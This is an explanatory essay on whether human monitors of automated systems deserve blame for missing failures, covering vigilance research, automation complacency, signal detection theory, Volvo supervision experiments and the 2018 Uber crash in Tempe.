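# Blame of human monitors who fail to notice automation failures

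## What a monitor is asked to do, and what blame for a miss involves

A monitor is a person whose task is to watch an automated system and step in when it fails. Monitors include motorists whose cars steer themselves, airline pilots flying on autopilot, control-room operators, and doctors who check a computer's reading of a scan. A miss occurs when a monitor notices a failure too late or not at all. When a miss kills someone, relatives, journalists, prosecutors and accident investigators want to know whether the monitor was at fault.

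People are bad at keeping watch when almost nothing happens, so a monitor can face blame for missing something that hardly anyone in the same position would have caught. Whether people consider such misses culpable, and whether they should, depends on what the job requires and what they mean by blame.

### The job

Suppose a commuter spends forty minutes on a motorway each morning in a car that can steer, brake and accelerate by itself. She switches the system on at the slip road, and her job is then to watch the road, monitor what the car is doing, and take over if it goes wrong. The system works without fault for months. Then one morning the car fails to slow for a stopped van, and she has a few seconds to notice that it is not braking, conclude that it will not, and brake herself.

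*Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that people need a minimum amount of time to sense an event, understand it and move, and that a design relying on a human supervisor has to allow for this. The essay says researchers discovered around 1950 that even trained operators struggle to pay attention to boring tasks. Two terms from that research recur in arguments about monitors. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or slowing of response, as a person keeps watching for rare signals. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has so far been reliable.

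Monitoring does not get easier as the machine improves. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group that advises companies on road tests, acknowledges in *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) that test drivers have to stay vigilant for longer stretches as the technology improves and failures become rarer. Our commuter gets almost none of the practice at catching errors that someone watching a bad system would get.

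### Partial automation and the test vehicle

By the industry's definitions, a person supervising a partly automated car is driving it, though she would probably say that the car does the driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. It calls Level 2 "partial driving automation", in which the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver must supervise it throughout. SAE's chart for general readers, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), states that people using Level 2 systems are driving even with their feet off the pedals, and that they must supervise constantly.

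These levels describe the role a designer has assigned to the human, not what the human actually does. SAE International explains that a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. Under SAE's *J3016* (2018), the same is true at Level 3, where the car drives itself but may prompt the human to take over. A user who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still the person who must respond. The levels do not specify whether the person assigned a role is able to carry it out.

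A test vehicle with a safety operator looks much the same from outside, since someone still sits at the wheel and mostly does nothing. But its developers usually intend it to drive unsupervised eventually, at Level 4 or 5, and the operator is there because it cannot yet be trusted to do so. SAE International says it is incorrect to classify a Level 4 design as Level 2 merely because a test driver has to supervise it on the road. The Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a safety operator of this kind.

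The difference matters for blame because the operator has accepted the job of watching. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's rules for road-testing automated vehicles, describes a test driver as someone who monitors the surroundings, supervises the vehicle and can take over immediately. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends that companies choose people with at least three years' driving experience and no serious moving violations in the past three, test them for drugs, and train them in the classroom and on a closed course before they drive in public traffic. It wants people who expect the system to fail. It also recommends at least two people in the car during early testing, so that one can attend only to safety. In July 2026 SAE International issued a procedure for certifying test drivers' skills, *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026).

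None of this applies to the commuter. The consortium's guidance expressly excludes Level 2, and what she knows about her car's limits may come from the owner's manual. The operator therefore has the clearer duty and the better preparation, but may be no better able to catch a failure two hours into a shift. Unlike the commuter, the operator also has an employer who decides how long the shift is and whether anyone sits in the other seat.

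### What "responsible" can mean

"The driver was responsible for the crash" might mean that her inaction helped cause it, that watching the road was her job, that she deserves blame, or that she owes compensation. People arguing about monitors easily shift from one of these meanings to another, and studies of public opinion do not all measure the same one.

*Causal responsibility* depends on whether the monitor contributed to the harm, that is, whether it would have happened if she had acted differently. *Blame* is an observer's judgement that a person is at fault for the harm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) lists beliefs, emotions and sanctions among the responses it can involve. The monitor is *culpable* if she deserves the blame. Surveys can measure how much people blame her, but not whether they are right to. *Legal liability* is what the law makes her answer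 for, through damages or punishment.

In *A Theory of Blame*, the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) do not use the word "responsibility" in their account, because they consider it "hopelessly equivocal" and because ratings of responsibility are less sensitive than ratings of blame to facts about intention, foreseeability and justification. If participants in a study are asked who was "responsible" for a crash, and the driver's inability to foresee it makes no difference to their answers, the wording of the question may account for part of the result.

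Researchers also use "blame" in a more legal sense. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who use the word interchangeably with "legally relevant fault", asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI. They first taught the jurors three tests: whether the party took less care than a reasonable one would, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable. Fault in this sense is still distinct from liability. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, a victim loses 100,000 dollars and bears 1 per cent of the fault, while a wealthy defendant bears 1 per cent and a poorer defendant 98 per cent. Under joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole sum due from any one defendant at fault, the wealthy defendant can end up paying 99,000 dollars.

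The word "control" causes similar trouble. SAE International strongly discourages saying that the driver or the system "has control", because the word's legal meanings have little to do with its engineering ones. For example, a lawyer who says that a monitor had control of the car may mean only that the pedals worked.

### The path model of blame

Malle and colleagues propose a path model of blame to explain how people get from an event such as a death on the road to a judgement that somebody is at fault. In this model, an observer works through a series of questions, and the answer to each determines what comes next.

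1. Has something happened that violates a norm? A pedestrian lies dead, and that is enough to start the process.
2. Did a person or a group cause it? If not, the observer may be angry or sad, but there is nobody to blame.
3. Did that person bring it about intentionally? Here the path forks.
4. If it was intentional, what were the person's reasons? Good ones, such as self-defence, reduce blame, and selfish or vengeful ones increase it.
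5. If it was unintentional, should the person have prevented it? This is the question of *obligation*.
6. And could the person have prevented it? This is the question of *capacity*.

A monitor's case nearly always falls on the unintentional branch. Causation is slightly odd here, because the machine did the harm and the monitor merely let it happen, but people seem to have no difficulty with that. In an earlier chapter, *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) note that when a dog bites a child in a park, people readily blame the owner who let it run loose. Obligation is even easier to establish. Malle and colleagues remark that when a car kills a pedestrian, everyone knows at once that drivers have a duty to prevent such things. A monitor's job title likewise makes the duty clear.

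The remaining condition is capacity, and almost every dispute about monitors concerns it. The observer must find both that the person could have foreseen the harm and that she was physically able to avert it. The commuter had a working brake pedal under her foot, so she appears to have met the physical requirement, but she may not have known that she needed to brake. The 2012 chapter also allows for people who lack capacity only on a particular occasion, because events "unfolded too quickly", and it predicts that observers will judge capacity by degrees and adjust blame to match. If observers follow the model, a monitor who could not have noticed in time should receive little or no blame, however clear her duty was.

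In every later case, one fact is enough to establish that the monitor was obliged to notice the failure. Establishing that they could have noticed it takes many facts, such as what was visible and when, how long they had been watching, and how fast people react. An observer in a hurry can confirm the obligation and then assume, without checking, that the monitor was able to meet it.

Malle and colleagues support the model with experiments from their own laboratory, in which participants read about a harm and could ask any questions before deciding who was to blame. Their questions mostly came in the order the model predicts. When the researchers offered pieces of information instead, people favoured the predicted ones even with only two seconds to accept or refuse. The evidence is weakest for unintentional harm, the branch of the model that concerns monitors. There, people often asked whether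 the person could have prevented the harm, but they also asked about background details and who else might have been involved. Because these experiments tested which information people seek, they cannot show that people weigh it well.

Nguyen and colleagues provide an outside check on the steps, which they turned into yes-or-no questions and used to compare parties who had caused harm unintentionally. When participants credited one party with more of the obligation and capacity to prevent the harm, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with about 58 per cent if the shares of fault were shuffled at random. When the answers for two parties were identical, their shares came within ten points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs, compared with 27 per cent by chance. The steps therefore predict fairly well which party gets more blame, but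 they are a poor guide to how much each gets. The participants also had an advantage over real jurors because the researchers gave them a one-line description of each factor, whereas no one tells a jury whether, for example, a tired driver could have seen the van.

In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman disputes the model's one-way sequence and argues that blame, causal reasoning and thoughts about what might have been all influence one another. If she is right, an observer who already blames the driver may for that reason come to believe that the driver could have braked, and asking about capacity would protect monitors from blame much less than the model suggests.

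### Three kinds of miss

"Could she have noticed in time?" conceals a comparison. It may mean could anyone, could a rested person who had just sat down, or could she, after two hours of nothing. Different answers give three kinds of miss:

- **(a)** Nobody could have noticed in time.
- **(b)** A fresh, alert observer would have noticed, but someone long on watch often would not.
- **(c)** The monitor chose to look away.

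A failure is *practically undetectable* if a person in the monitor's position, after the same time on watch, could not be expected to notice it in time. Every miss of kind (a) involves such a failure. A miss of kind (b) does too when the lapse is so common after that long on watch that expecting better would be unreasonable. People disagree most about these cases, because the monitor had the ability to notice the failure at the start of the watch and lost it through watching.

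Few real crashes involve such a letter. Suppose the commuter is two hours into a longer trip than usual, travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) at dusk. Her car runs into an unlit van that has stopped in her lane. The van came into view 150 metres ahead, five seconds before the impact. With the brakes fully on, the car needs about 56 metres to stop. On every earlier occasion, the car had begun to brake for a stationary vehicle at around 80 metres. Four seconds before the impact, she looked down at the screen for two seconds to change the music.

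An engineer hired by her lawyer measures her time to respond from the 80-metre point, because until then the car was behaving as it always had and there was no failure to notice. From there she had 0.8 seconds before even full braking would come too late. Nobody can notice that a car is *not* doing something and respond in that time, so this is a miss of kind (a).

A psychologist counts from the moment the van appeared, at 150 metres, which leaves the driver just over three seconds to begin braking. A rested driver who had just taken the wheel would have seen a stationary van and braked without waiting to find out what the car would do, but many drivers would have waited after two uneventful hours. The psychologist classifies the miss as kind (b).

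The prosecutor is interested in the music. The driver still had about two seconds to start braking when she looked down, and almost none when she looked up. She chose to look away, which makes it kind (c).

All three start from the same facts but disagree about when the failure began and whom to compare her with. The prosecutor has also skipped the question of whether she would have braked if she had kept her eyes on the road. Looking away affected the outcome only if she would have. If a driver in her state would probably have watched the van get closer without braking, looking away was careless but made no difference. The car's recording can show where her eyes were, but not what she would have seen if she had been watching the road.

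## Experiments on watching for rare automation failures

The psychologist in the commuter's case compared a driver two hours into a trip with one who had just taken the wheel. The research behind that comparison began with radar in the Second World War. British airborne observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for blips from German submarines. They had extensive training and every reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for an investigation, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth took it on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research written with tank crews in mind.

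### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth used a dial in place of a radar screen. A pointer moved round it in equal steps and occasionally took a double step, which the watcher had to report. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he showed that people detected fewer double steps as the two-hour sessions went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a loss of about 10 per cent after the first half hour, with a slower decline after that.

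Later experiments with many other tasks found the same decline in performance. At least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes, and it is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes. If supervising a car is similar to these tasks, most of the decline would occur within a forty-minute commute, and a test driver's performance would fall much less in the second hour than in the first half hour.

Watchers also missed signals before they had had time to tire. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review by psychologists at Dalhousie University, reproduces results from three laboratories that showed people about thirty signals an hour. At the start, these watchers missed between 15 and 33 per cent of the signals. Detection then fell from about 85 per cent to 75 in one laboratory, and from roughly 70 per cent to just above 50 in the other two.

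A stopped van is much easier to see than a pointer's double step, and people detect strong, long-lasting signals more reliably than faint or brief ones. But detection gets worse as signals become rarer, and one braking failure after months of commuting is far rarer than thirty signals an hour.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A watcher who fails to report a signal may have been unable to tell it from the background, or may have suspected something and decided it was probably nothing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to watchkeeping since the early 1960s, is a way to tell these cases apart. In this theory, each look gives the watcher some evidence that something is wrong. The amount of evidence varies from look to look even when all is well, but it is higher on average during a failure.

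*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = (average evidence during a failure − average evidence in normal running) ÷ standard deviation

The *criterion* is the amount of evidence the watcher needs before reporting a failure. Raising it reduces false alarms and increases misses without changing sensitivity.

Where she should set it depends on how often failures occur and on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a given look falls during a failure. The criterion that keeps total cost lowest, in standard deviations above the normal average, is

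c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

As failures become rarer, p falls and β rises, and a sensible watcher demands more evidence before she acts.

Suppose an operator checks a pump's vibration reading once a minute. Measured in standard deviations, the readings average 0 when the pump is sound and 2.5 when it is failing, so d′ is 2.5. She regards a missed failure as ten times as bad as a needless shutdown, and she always uses the best criterion. Over the years, engineers make the pump fail less often, while her ability to tell a bad reading from a good one stays the same.

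| Readings that show a real failure | Best criterion | Failures she misses | False alarms on sound readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.2 | 10% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.2 | 37% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 72% | 0.1% |

With the best pump, she misses 72 per cent of failures. She could go back to her old criterion and catch 90 per cent of them, but she would then shut down a sound pump about 113 times for every real failure.

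The result depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a needless shutdown. If the monitor thought it a thousand times as bad, her best criterion for the rarest failures would be 1.25, and she would miss only 11 per cent of them. A driver's situation looks more like this, since missing a pedestrian is far worse than braking unnecessarily. But with that criterion, the monitor would also react to about one in ten harmless readings, and a driver who braked that often would soon switch the automation off.

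People watching for signals become stricter about what they report when signals are rare. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment that Baddeley and Colquhoun published in 1969, in which a row of six discs appeared every two seconds and the signal was a disc slightly larger than the rest. The proportion of rows with a signal ranged from 2 to 36 per cent. When signals were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them and gave fewer false alarms, as they would if they had adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal.

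### Why detection falls during a watch

The criterion may also explain the vigilance decrement. During a session, watchers learn how rare signals are and become more reluctant to report one. False alarms should then fall along with detections, while sensitivity stays the same. Broadbent and Gregory found this pattern in the 1960s. Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977 and found that the criterion almost always became stricter. Sensitivity fell less often, and by about 20 per cent when it did.

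A rival account, the depleted-resources view, holds that watching is hard work. Each decision about whether something is a signal uses mental capacity, and over a long watch people use it faster than they recover it. Sensitivity should therefore fall, especially when decisions come quickly and depend on memory. An experiment that Parasuraman published in 1979 fits this prediction well. Participants listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Sensitivity fell only when the sounds came at the faster rate and listeners had to compare each one with a remembered loudness. It did not fall at either rate when listeners had to pick out a tone in a burst of noise, which required no such comparison. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, across a much wider range of tasks than earlier reviewers had supposed.

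Other psychologists think that watchers have too little to do rather than too much, so they daydream, look away or doze, and miss what happens. If so, a busier task should help, and sometimes it does. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that Adams and his associates gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch and found little or no decline in performance over several hours. But when Jerison gave people three displays instead of one, their performance began to fall from the first signal.

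False alarms should help decide between these explanations, because a stricter criterion reduces them and a loss of sensitivity alone does not. But mind wandering also reduces them, because someone who is not attending reports nothing. Suppose that a watcher reports 90 per cent of signals and mistakenly reports 10 per cent of non-signals when she is attending, but her mind is elsewhere for a fifth of the session. Over the whole session, she reports 72 per cent of signals and 8 per cent of non-signals. From those totals, the standard calculation gives a sensitivity of 2.0 instead of 2.6 and a stricter criterion, although neither her sensitivity nor her criterion changed while she was attending.

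*The vigilance decrement* raises this problem with the evidence for lost sensitivity, and adds that many studies recorded very few false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate. The review disputes lost sensitivity as the explanation for the decline in detections, but treats the decline itself as a robust finding 75 years on.

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or eliminate the decline in watchers' performance. In 1958, Jenkins found that 30-second pauses every five minutes markedly improved performance. A telephone call provides little rest, so wandering attention explains its effect better than exhaustion does. Mackworth also tried urging watchers to be especially attentive, but this made no difference, which is evidence against the view that monitors miss signals because they aren't trying hard enough.

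### Automation complacency

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who had only one task, pilots and control-room operators have other work, and the automation exists partly to free them for it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, and then ask those people to watch the automation, which people do badly. The operator also loses the practice she would need to take over.

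In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

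So the failures were visible to someone with nothing else to do. People with other tasks missed them because they had stopped looking at a gauge that the automation seemed to be handling well. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed this explanation in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to manual tasks that compete with it. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

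In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had already objected to the word "complacency". They argued that a person with several things to watch should rarely check whatever rarely fails. A missed failure therefore does not show that she checked too rarely. To show that, a researcher must work out how often an ideal monitor would have checked and find that the real one checked less often. Suppose a fault becomes dangerous after ten seconds, and the best schedule allows one look every thirty seconds because the monitor has other things to check. A monitor who follows that schedule perfectly will still fail to see two in three of these faults before they become dangerous.

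Moray and Inagaki are right that a low detection rate does not by itself show that a monitor was complacent. This also applies to a reviewer who approves an AI system's output hundreds of times a day. But their argument is a better defence of a pilot than of a commuter supervising a partly automated car, because the pilot's other tasks were assigned as part of the job. The commuter has only the road and the car to watch, and if something else is competing for her attention, she probably brought it with her.

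### The Volvo test-track experiments

Even a driver who keeps watching the road may not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) put 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation or as test drivers, at the wheel of a car that steered itself round a test track. It followed another vehicle at up to 70 kilometres an hour. For half an hour the car drove almost faultlessly, apart from a deliberate lapse in one of the three experiments. Then the vehicle in front swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have glimpsed the obstacle on a bend 14 seconds before reaching it, but the vehicle in front then hid it again.

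In the first experiment, 30 drivers received a short instruction to supervise the car and no reminders. The car braked for the obstacle by itself two seconds before impact, and by then only one driver had begun to steer. During the half hour, all 30 had taken their eyes off the road for more than two seconds at a time, and 11 had done so for more than eight. One driver spent 39.6 seconds looking at the centre of the steering wheel. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

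In the remaining two experiments the car did not brake, and 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. These drivers had fuller instructions, and the car reminded them whenever they looked away for too long. Many of those who crashed were watching the road. In the second experiment, all five drivers who hit the bag were looking at the path ahead throughout the last five seconds.

The abstract overstates this by saying that all 21 crashed "with their eyes on the conflict object". In the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who avoided the obstacle. Looking away mattered, but it does not explain all the crashes.

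The interviews suggest why drivers crashed. Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Some had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, since it had dealt with everything else. Across the second and third experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for drivers who did not crash. The drivers who were looking straight ahead had seen the obstacle, or had every chance to, but missed that the automation was failing to respond to it.

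Some drivers may have taken the danger less seriously than they would on a public road, because they knew they were in a study, a backup safety driver was on board, and the obstacles were soft. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Nobody drove the same route by hand or met the obstacle in the first minute, so the experiments cannot show how many drivers would have hit it anyway. The 28 per cent figure therefore measures how supervisors performed after half an hour, but is only an uncertain guide to how much that half hour worsened their performance.

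### Training, instructions and reminders

The Volvo reminders changed where drivers looked. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds or reported extreme sleepiness. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received reminders looked at the road ahead 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for drivers who did not.

Crashes were harder to reduce. Before the third experiment, drivers had half an hour of training, in most cases in a classroom. They learned that the car did not detect objects on the road, and were taken through a scenario in which the driver had to brake or steer round one. Of these drivers, 27 per cent crashed, compared with 31 per cent of those who had only read a two-page manual. Half of the trained group also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel, and 9 of those 30 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30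 who received no reminders. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from training, but it would have shown if training had eliminated crashes.

Experiencing an earlier failure did not protect every driver either. In the second experiment, each driver's car drifted into the neighbouring lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag, and six of the 16 drivers did not steer it back. Five of the 16 later hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that experiencing one type of failure may not prepare people for another, or that trust may recover within 15 minutes.

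More practice might work better than more explanation. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals did better in a later test than people who trained with rare ones, even when signals in the test were rare. It also describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider (1981), in which several hundred practice trials made a detection task automatic and the vigilance decrement did not appear. Both findings favour letting monitors practise on a system that fails often, which a simulator can provide. But road hazards vary far more than laboratory signals, so drivers probably could not learn to respond to all of them automatically. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's advice to choose test drivers who expect the system to fail is sensible, but more than a quarter of the Volvo drivers still waited too long after hearing in some detail that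 their system would fail.

### Time to take over

Researchers also measure how long people need to resume driving once the car signals them to. In the Level 3 simulator study *Highly automated driving*, the car sounded an alert and showed a message when it encountered a situation it could not handle. Drivers, who might have been reading until then, had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button.

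Partial automation often fails without any alert, so the supervisor must realise on her own that she needs to step in. The Volvo drivers had about three seconds after the obstacle came into full view. At 70 kilometres an hour, a car with brakes like the commuter's needs about 24 metres to stop, so they had roughly 1.8 seconds to begin braking hard. A driver who waited to see whether the car would brake two seconds before impact, as it did in the first experiment, would have had 0.8 seconds left. She might have had slightly longer if she steered round the obstacle instead.

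People also drive worse just after they take over from automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues, who compared ordinary driving with automatic steering in an obstacle-avoidance task. With automatic steering, people looked further ahead, but when they took the wheel they drove less steadily and came closer in time to a collision. The proposed explanation is that steering normally links drivers' hand movements to where they look, and automation breaks that link. Timing when a driver touches the wheel therefore underestimates how long she takes to regain control.

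### Which misses belong to kind (b)

In the laboratory experiments, detection fell during the watch while the signals stayed the same, so some late misses were clearly ones a fresh observer would have avoided. Most late misses, however, were probably not of this kind. In the laboratory where detection fell from about 67 per cent to about 50, observers missed about 33 signals in a hundred when fresh and about 50 when tired, so roughly two-thirds of the late misses would have happened at the start of the watch too. An investigator explaining a single missed signal cannot tell which group it belongs to.

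The cockpit failures fit kind (b) more clearly. People who had only the gauges to watch caught them, but people who had other work and a steady automatic routine often missed them after 20 minutes. These lapses depended on the monitor's other work as well as on how long she had been watching.

The Volvo drivers who kept their eyes on the road and waited for the car to act probably belong there as well, although this is an inference, since there was no comparison group of fresh drivers. It is harder to call the failure practically undetectable, because 72 per cent of drivers avoided the obstacle after supervising the car for the same half hour. Expecting any one driver to avoid it is therefore not obviously unreasonable. But more than one in four did not, and it is unlikely that each of them was unusually careless.

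Drivers who looked away are the hardest to classify. Someone who picks up a phone has chosen to stop watching, which is kind (c), and this is why the Tempe operator's glances away from the road mattered so much to her case. But the drivers in the first Volvo experiment were not allowed to use their phones. Their eyes closed or drifted to the scenery, the cabin or the middle of the steering wheel. It would be odd to say that the driver who fell asleep, at least, had chosen to look away.

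## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was alone in a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had equipped with its own automated driving system. The car was driving itself round an 11.2-mile test loop, and her job was to watch the road and the system. She had a phone with her. At 9:58 p.m. the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe at a point with no crosswalk.

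The most detailed public account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. NTSB investigators had the car's sensor logs, video from a camera facing the driver's seat, and records of what Vasquez's phone had been streaming.

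According to the NTSB, the car had been in autonomous mode for about 19 minutes since Vasquez last re-engaged the system. She had been on public roads for 39 minutes, mostly with the automation on. In laboratory studies, the vigilance decrement is usually complete by then. She had also completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training.

### What the car detected and what it did

The car's sensors registered Herzberg well before the impact, but the software did not work out that she was crossing the road.

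| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing registered yet | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar registers Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, registers an unknown object; software treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
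| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle again, fully in the car's path; software identifies an emergency but holds off braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | System disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

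Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was moving steadily from left to right. It treated her as stationary or, when it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane, predicted that she would continue along that lane. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

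Uber had also limited the car's emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking force faster than a set rate, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her. If the car could still avoid the collision within the limits after that second, it braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

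The company wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, a reasonable concern in a car that misidentifies things. But the design meant that in the worst emergencies the car first warned the operator too late for her to act. When the software identified the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Based on the police's later measurement of its brakes, it needed about 21 metres to stop from that speed. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so if it had braked hard immediately, it would probably still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly. Instead it hit her at 39 miles an hour, having slowed a little mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

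The Volvo came with a system that could warn the driver of a pedestrian and brake automatically. Uber set up its cars to switch this system off whenever the automated driving system was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the variations the car missed her because braking gave her time to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

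Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results may be too favourable. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo which system would have priority, and left Volvo's braking on. The two systems had been incompatible, but Uber could have fixed this before the crash.

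### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. A stopping sum gives a rough check. The distance a car needs is what it covers while the driver reacts plus what it covers under braking:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. The car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second. Tempe police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. Not every driver brakes that hard, so the table also gives a figure for 7 metres per second squared. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is a common assumption for an alert driver, while American road designers use 2.5 seconds to allow for slower drivers.

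| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total, braking at 9 m/s² | Total, braking at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 30 m | 52 m | 59 m |
| 2.5 seconds | 50 m | 72 m | 79 m |

At a steady 45 miles an hour, a car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. The Uber car was going slightly slower, and the NTSB puts it 350 feet (107 metres) from Herzberg when the radar first detected her. All four drivers in the table stop well within that distance.

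The radar registered Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but a person might not have noticed her so soon. The car was then at the end of a curve, about to come out from under an overpass, and she was in the turning lanes on the left. The NTSB cites research showing that drivers on a curve usually look only at their own side of the road. It therefore repeats the calculation from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car reached the straight and was 243 feet (74 metres) away. Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's, where an attentive driver would normally have been looking.

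From 74 metres, both drivers with the shorter reaction time stop comfortably. Of the two with the longer reaction time, the one who brakes fully stops with two metres to spare, and the one who brakes less hard hits Herzberg at about 18 miles an hour if she is still in the car's path.

The NTSB allows less time than this, saying that a driver had to begin full braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection. It seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time to impact. But a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed. Calculated from the distances, the limits are about 2.6 seconds from the start of the straight, or 4.2 seconds from the first detection. This makes the NTSB's conclusion a little stronger than its figures suggest, provided that a driver would have noticed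 Herzberg when the car reached the straight.

### When Herzberg became noticeable

Four nights after the crash, an officer in dark clothes stood on North Mill Avenue with a bicycle while another officer drove the same Volvo towards her at 5 miles an hour. The driver could see her from 637 feet. He was driving slowly and knew there would be a pedestrian, so the police reduced this distance to allow for ordinary drivers.

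Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness, attacks the police's method in a four-part critique of the case. In *Death By Uber Part 2*, he explains that police multiplied the distance by 0.67 to represent a larger group of drivers, by 0.5 because a real driver would not expect a pedestrian, and by 0.67 again to cover 85 per cent of drivers. That left 143 feet (44 metres), or 2.2 seconds of travel. The police assumed that a driver would react in 0.6 to 1.25 seconds and concluded that the collision was avoidable.

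The stopping-distance calculation supports this conclusion for only part of the police's range of reaction times. Full braking takes 22 of the 44 metres, which leaves 1.1 seconds to react. A driver at the slow end of the range would still have reached Herzberg's path, though at low speed and perhaps after she had walked clear. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have reached it at about 27 miles an hour.

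Green thinks even 143 feet is too high an estimate. When the car was 637 feet away, Herzberg was not where the test officer stood and had probably not yet stepped off the central median. Green applies the same reductions to 350 feet instead and gets 79 feet, which would leave a driver about 1.2 seconds.

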